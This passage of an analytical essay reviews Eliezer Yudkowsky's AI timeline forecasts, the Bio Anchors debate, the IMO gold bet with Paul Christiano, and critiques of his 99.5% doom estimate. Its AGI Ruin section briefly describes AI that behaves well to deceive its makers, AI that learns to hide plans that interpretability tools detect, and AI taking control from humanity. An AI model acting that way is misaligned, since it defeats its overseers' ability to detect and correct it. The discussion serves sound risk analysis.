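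Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law" against Cotra, the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. He objected to her assumption that better algorithms steadily halve the computing power needed. On that view, he said, the techniques of 2006 should play professional Go if given 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, but in 2006 researchers could barely train a network more than a few layers deep. He expected the builders of AGI to find a different method that needed less computing power, rather than a faster version of the one in Cotra's estimate.

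Near the end, the imaginary Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky is inconsistent in calling the estimate both uninformative and predictably too high. He admits "there's some justice to that" and splits his view into two claims: that biological estimates reveal very little about when AGI will arrive and, based on his own model, that Cotra's dates are too late. The two claims need separate tests, because a date can be right by luck or wrong because of a bad input, whether or not the method is sound.

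He put no date on the second claim. He called naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", but acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He came closest to naming a year when he said that if the world ended through a method as inefficient as gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections, it probably ended "before say 2040(???)". Otherwise he advised people to plan on no more than two years' warning, much as he had in "There's No Fire Alarm".

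Yudkowsky argued for earlier dates on the grounds that knowledge accumulates. In 1960, if someone had an unlimited computer, the known method of getting AGI that used the least computation might have been to rerun evolution. Gradient descent had since reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected later discoveries to bring it closer to the amount needed to run one brain. He called this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who insisted on using biology. The argument implies that Cotra's dates were too late, but it doesn't show by how much.

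### What a thousand-fold error does

The effect of a wrong anchor on the forecast date depends on how fast "effective computation" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows. If the true requirement is *k* times the estimate, and effective computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, the date moves by log *k* / log *g* years.

If the estimate is off by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, the date moves by about 25 years when effective computation doubles every 2.5 years, but by only about 5 when it quadruples every year. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, which corresponds to about 140 years at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors is therefore much stronger when growth is slow. But if a forecaster assumes slow growth and growth turns out to be fast, the whole forecast will be too late.

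### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said Cotra had not assumed that AGI would come from the methods of 2020, but had estimated when one brute-force route would become affordable. By then, he argued, somebody would have taken that route or a cheaper one, so her dates were a "soft upper bound". He also defends this reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

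A bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky had said it probably wouldn't. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably succeed. Language models have since gone far past GPT-4. Their makers added new training methods as well as scale, so nobody has tested exactly what Yudkowsky described, but Karnofsky's guess looks more accurate so far. Yudkowsky also didn't expect much from "mixture-of-experts", a now-standard way of dividing a large model into parts and using only some of them at a time.

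The soft bound defends Cotra's method better than it defends her date. In passages Karnofsky quotes, she agreed that routes to AGI that need less compute ought to make her dates too late. She weighed this against reasons the dates might be too early, and decided to treat the result as "a rough central estimate".

Karnofsky also answered the 20-watt analogy. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought something similar was true of computation. This is a good reply because it gives a reason, based on observation, to count FLOP rather than watts. It doesn't show that an AI needs as many FLOP as a brain, and an estimate based on the brain could still be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

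He thought Yudkowsky had also overstated Platt's law, since his own median was forty years away. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, fitted a line to past forecasts, and it matched the law poorly. The match looked better after Barnett dropped every forecast later than 2100, which left a median of 25 years.

Other commenters thought that *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* misrepresented Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, pointed to Moravec's projection that $10 million supercomputers would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. He took Moravec to be predicting transformative effects sometime between those dates. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the 1988 book, which would mean 2028. Yudkowsky's response was about a different text, from 1998, in which he thought Moravec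 might have been updating a forecast that was starting to look unlikely, so it doesn't explain the 1988 passages. If the commenters are right, the essay's first example of a failed forecast hasn't failed yet, and in late 2026 it looks like a good forecast. That undercuts the "never works" in Yudkowsky's subtitle, though his argument about keys and locks doesn't depend on Moravec having been wrong.

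Commenters also debated the objection about old algorithms. Carl Shulman argued that hardware had driven more of AI's progress than human research effort had, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of hardware would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm makes good use of extra computation only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly allow scaling to continue.

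Christiano offered evidence from chess. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But the old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play on any hardware. So Yudkowsky was right about Go, and Shulman could still be right that faster hardware usually brings the next algorithm within reach.

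Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's points persuasive, the rejection of the anchors and the warning about changes of method. To illustrate the first, he imagined a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and forecasts space travel for the year when ships will be as big as the Moon. With a little fudging, that year is 2052. But he noted that Moravec's forecast, as Yudkowsky described it, had been too early, so past failures were a poor reason to think Cotra's was too late. He concluded that the report warranted an update of more than "literally zero". He called Yudkowsky's alternative "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it" and said he didn't know how to update towards it.

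Alexander also changed several of Cotra's inputs, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had assumed faster progress in algorithms but slower progress in hardware and less spending, so the changes partly cancelled out. This made the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it was.

### How the forecasts have aged

Cotra was the first to revise her forecast, bringing her median forward to 2040 in August 2022, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress.

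Alexander revisited the question in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that Cotra had been about right on spending and the price of computation. Her large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Overall, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the observed figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

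A rough calculation gives the same year. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 10^33. Training compute would reach the anchor in just under ten years if it grew 10.7-fold a year, and in eighteen if it grew 3.6-fold. Cotra also expected growth in spending to slow after 2025. At the observed rate of 10.7-fold a year, a thousand-fold error in the anchor would move the date by only about three years.

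Cotra had written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Image classification was a poor guide to that progress because it was an easy task by then, with less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky had responded to her estimate of algorithmic progress with a joke about "tunable underdetermined parameters" that happen to produce thirty years. He had picked out the input that went wrong, though he didn't say what it should be.

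Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a change in AI methods that would make the calculations useless, since none had come by 2026. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or somebody would find something better before 2050, and so far the first seems to be happening. He therefore looks right that Cotra's dates were too late. His claim that very little can be learned from Cotra's method looks too strong, because correcting one input would have brought the forecast close to what many people now expect. Both judgments are provisional because, by Alexander's account, AGI has not arrived, so he is judging one forecast mainly by its agreement with newer ones.

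### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, while the essay was still unpublished, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and competed for credit as forecasters. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

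Yudkowsky's own wording had been "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano argued on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* for a stricter condition, that the AI must exist before the contest.

The difference turned out not to matter. On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced a gold-level score by an experimental language model, in a statement quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. Both systems solved every problem except the hardest, and five out of six was just enough for the medal. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it.

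The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that Yudkowsky and Christiano gave to the actual outcome. For a "yes" that is log2(16/8) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour. A "no" would have put Christiano ahead by log2(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now, on this evidence alone, give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought that was far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely. Another commenter, who gave it 30%, beat him by 0.9 bits, which is almost as large as Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano.

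Christiano had said in advance that a "yes" would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which is one bit of evidence. It would also raise his chance of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, from 30% to perhaps 50%, or about 1.2 bits. But he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so someone who believed in gradual progress had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

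The last step to IMO gold was small, which further weakens the case for a hard takeoff. Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes, so gold took only one more. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

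Yudkowsky and Christiano had failed to find a cleaner test of their disagreement. Yudkowsky named outcomes that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. A bet on the economy doubling might not settle until the end was close. The Olympiad bet gave no evidence about doom, because AI systems are about equally likely to win a gold medal whether or not people can control them.

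## Near-certain doom with an uncertain date, 2022 to 2026

On 1 April 2022, four months after his attack on biological anchors, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes his opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it from 0% to 0%, so people should aim to die having made a better effort.

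The post was dated April Fools' Day, which left readers unsure how seriously to take him. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke, and Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title and that answer were jokes, the zeros were figures of speech, and the rest was Yudkowsky's real opinion.

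Not everyone at MIRI was nearly certain of doom. The same colleague had surveyed the research staff a year earlier, and five people answered. They put the chance of misaligned AI ruining the future at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, an average of 80%.

Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit. One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but a 0.5% chance only to 1%. He said he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance was around 50%, because effort could raise the chance most then. His estimate had since fallen a long way on this scale, as going from 50% to 0.5% takes 7.6 bits and requires evidence about 200 times more likely if humanity is doomed than if it isn't.

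### The reasons for near-certainty

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his case in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI powerful enough to change the world if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that anyone who could get the risk of an AGI killing everybody below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. On this view the true odds are either very high or very low, which helps explain why he doesn't give figures like 60%.

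Yudkowsky thought the alignment problem was solvable, but he was pessimistic about present methods and the time available. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He attributed most of the danger to the lack of a second try. Engineers usually learn from failure, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but he expected many problems to appear only in dangerous ones. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to fool its makers. If that problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of the others will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving people.

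Developers also don't understand the systems they train. Training adjusts enormous numbers of parameters until the outputs look right, but an AI could produce those outputs while pursuing a very different goal. Yudkowsky's main evidence was evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. He didn't expect tools for reading an AI's thoughts to solve the problem. Discovering that an AI is planning to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build one that isn't, and penalizing an AI for the plans a tool detects partly teaches it to hide them.

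Yudkowsky thought alignment research had made little progress. Soares had already concluded in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. In the April post, Yudkowsky dismissed Christiano's proposals as far too complicated to work in time. He expected that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, would at best give some company's managers a speculative warning, and that they would find reasons to ignore it.

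The remaining reason was competition. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If a careful company stopped, he argued, a careless one would destroy the world instead, and his usual example of a careless one was Facebook's laboratory. He therefore thought that the first developers of AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he didn't advocate this. He also thought that an AI able to do anything on that scale would be able to kill everyone.

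Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of doom rose from 50% mostly because his opinion of other people had changed. The lack of a second try can't explain the rise, because he had believed since 2002 that a single mistake could be fatal. In a 2023 interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, published as *Full Transcript*, he recalled a conference on AI risk that Elon Musk had attended. He had hoped that powerful people were finally going to act. The conference instead led to OpenAI, founded in 2015 with the aim of sharing AI widely, which he considered close to the worst possible response. Soares had been so impressed by a conference in Puerto Rico, probably the same one, that he gave humanity a double-digit chance of success, though he later lowered it again.

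Together, these obstacles can make doom nearly certain even if no single one does. If survival requires getting past four independent obstacles, each with a 27% chance of success, the chance of getting past all four is about 0.5%. But the obstacles are probably not independent. If alignment turned out to be easy, trained systems would also be easier to understand, and a company might need less of a lead to finish safely. The chance of getting past all four would then be well above 0.5%.

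The whole argument could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is mistaken in a way that gives humanity even odds of survival. That alone makes the chance of survival 0.5%, so anyone who puts doom at 99.5% has no room for more doubt than this. Yudkowsky answered on Bankless that he was certainly wrong about something, but that mistakes rarely help. An engineer who misunderstands rockets doesn't usually find that the rocket flies twice as high on half the fuel. This is a fair point about rockets, which need nearly everything to go right. Much of his critics' disagreement with him is over whether aligning an AI is like that.

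### "How the hell would I know?"

Nobody can work out from these reasons when superintelligence will arrive. When the Bankless hosts asked how long humanity had, Yudkowsky replied, "How the hell would I know?" and repeated the stories about Fermi and the Wright brothers from his 2017 essay. Then he said it could be three years or fifteen, or sixteen if there was an "AI winter", a long slump in progress. He didn't expect it to take fifty years unless a giant catastrophe hit civilisation first.

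Counted from 2023, that gives a very loose range of 2026 to 2039. The sixteen looks like a joke, since he had hoped earlier in the interview for a winter lasting ten years, and here it delays the end by only one year. He attached no probabilities, and "could be three years" would have been true even if he thought it unlikely. That three years have passed is therefore almost no evidence against him.

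He was more definite about the order of events, predicting in *Full Transcript* that a superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. He gave ChatGPT no chance of ending the world and didn't really expect its line of technology to do so, though he said something like GPT-7 might. He also admitted that he had not expected ChatGPT.

The following month he wrote an article for *Time* in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) quotes the article at length. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or thirty years. On Bankless he had thought there might be three or fifteen years left, and much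 of his near-certainty comes from the gap between the two estimates.

Yudkowsky's view of politics changed faster than his view of the odds of survival. On Bankless he had said that anybody hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, and that any hope probably lay in a technical solution, but in *Time* he called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. MIRI then made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI (2024) explained in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

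MIRI gave no odds that this new plan would work. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it admitted that its past was a poor guide for donors because it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before, except for the publicity around a book that Yudkowsky and Soares had published that September.

MIRI became more willing to talk about dates. Some time after October 2024, it published *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, an explanation for general readers. Its researchers "would not be surprised" if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. They said this was a guess based on how much AI had improved, with no formal method behind it. Yudkowsky's own guess was that developers needed between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT.

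This was clearer than MIRI's 2017 update, but it still covered almost any date before the mid-2040s. MIRI also said that no observation or theory ruled out either superintelligence within a year or a long stall while researchers looked for new methods.

### What the 99.5% refers to

In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it would kill everyone. They want governments to make sure that nobody builds one. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening".

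The figure people most often attach to Yudkowsky comes from a *New York Times* profile, which DT Next's *DoomsdAI* reprinted in 2025. The reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him when they first met that there was a 99.5% chance AI was going to kill him. As reported, the figure isn't conditional on anyone building a superintelligence. Taken literally, it therefore implies at least a 99.5% chance that someone builds one within the reporter's lifetime, and at least a 99.5% chance that it kills everyone.

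A 99.5% chance of doom whatever happens is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says. It would leave at most a 0.5% chance that governments stop AI for good, yet MIRI has made persuading them to do so its main work. The number makes more sense as the chance of doom if somebody builds a superintelligence, or if the world carries on as it is. But he may have meant it literally, since he has said that people should keep fighting even when the odds are terrible.

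Soares's usual figure is "above 95%". In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported a similar view from him, that there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. The 2014 figure assumes that somebody builds advanced AI, and it is about whether safeguards fail, which would not necessarily kill everyone. He has not been this pessimistic throughout, since he had higher hopes after Puerto Rico.

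### The chance of doom by a given year

To get from a figure like 99% to a forecast, one has to add a view about dates:

P(doom by year *T*) = P(superintelligence by *T*) × P(doom if superintelligence arrives by *T*)

If the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 50% and the chance that it kills everyone is 99%, the chance of doom by 2030 is 49.5%. This calculation leaves out other ways humanity could die and assumes that doom follows soon after superintelligence arrives.

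| Chance of superintelligence by 2030 | Doom by 2030, if superintelligence is 50% likely to cause it | Doom by 2030, if superintelligence is 99% likely to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 89.1% |

Yudkowsky is so sure that superintelligence would bring doom that his probability of doom by a given year nearly equals his probability of superintelligence by that year, whether he says 99% or 99.5%. He could be nearly certain of doom eventually and still think it unlikely by 2030. He has never published a probability distribution over dates that would show whether he does. If Caplan wins their bet because nobody has built a superintelligence by 2030, that will be evidence about the date, but almost none about whether superintelligence would bring doom.

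Two people can reach nearly the same forecast from very different opinions. Someone who gives a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 40% chance that it ends in disaster puts the combined risk at 30%. Someone who gives a 30% chance of superintelligence by then and a 99% chance of disaster puts it at 29.7%.

The two factors also affect each other. If making AI safe takes thirty years, a superintelligence that arrives in 2060 is less likely to kill everyone than one that arrives in 2028. Someone who accepts all of Yudkowsky's arguments but expects slower progress should therefore be less certain of doom than he is. He seems to have agreed in 2013, when he said a date of 2083 would be a huge relief.

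### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Most people can't check these arguments themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* because the "death with dignity" post was frightening people, especially newcomers to the field. He thought they should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

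Garfinkel gave examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky. The early ones were the forecasts of nanotechnology by 2010 and of a superhuman AI built by the institute. The later ones are harder to score. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had thought that a small team with little computing power could set off an enormous jump in economic output. Garfinkel pointed out that data and huge amounts of computing power had since proved central to progress. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent preferences to predict how an advanced AI will behave. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account.

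Garfinkel himself called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. Critics replied that one could do the same to any prominent person. They objected most to the nanotechnology forecast, which Yudkowsky made at about twenty and has since disowned. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky still held the views in the later examples, so it made no sense to demand that he admit he had been wrong.

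Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology forecast mattered because it was so similar to the current one. Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for years, come to the unusual and extreme view that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and helped found an organisation because of it. Garfinkel's argument seems right to me as far as dates go.

 

The forecast is weaker evidence about the 99% estimate, because Yudkowsky's misses were mostly about when and how a technology would arrive. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so his claims about what would happen afterward remain untested.

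Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in the comments. He thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still give his worldview a lot of weight. For example, Yudkowsky might be 90% sure of the ideas behind a research project when everyone else is 10% sure. A reader who halves his figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight ends up at 20.5%, about twice everyone else's figure. Ngo argued that a factor of two rarely matters to a donor choosing between uncertain projects.

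Garfinkel replied that an original thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Another commenter showed why, guessing that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom at 99.99%. If AI is that likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves the future in only one world in 10,000. At 99.5%, it is one in 200, and at 50%, one in two. Ngo is right that Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to take his ideas seriously. But a donor choosing between AI and pandemics also needs to know how likely doom is, and Garfinkel's examples are a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's estimate.

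### Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that Christiano was the person who disagreed with him and had a coherent technical view. Christiano had replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in June 2022, with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that dangerous systems might come soon. He thought Yudkowsky had raised many good considerations but drawn much stronger conclusions than his arguments supported.

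One of Christiano's main disagreements with Yudkowsky was that he thought developers could learn a great deal from failures in weaker systems, even if they have to get the first dangerous one right. He also expected AI to be useful for alignment research before it could overpower everyone. Yudkowsky had allowed that researchers could deliberately produce some of the later problems early, in the laboratory, but he thought this would help only if they foresaw all the deadly ones, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that still worked in a far more capable system. The two therefore disagree mainly about how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to worry about this, but nothing that would justify a figure like 99.5%.
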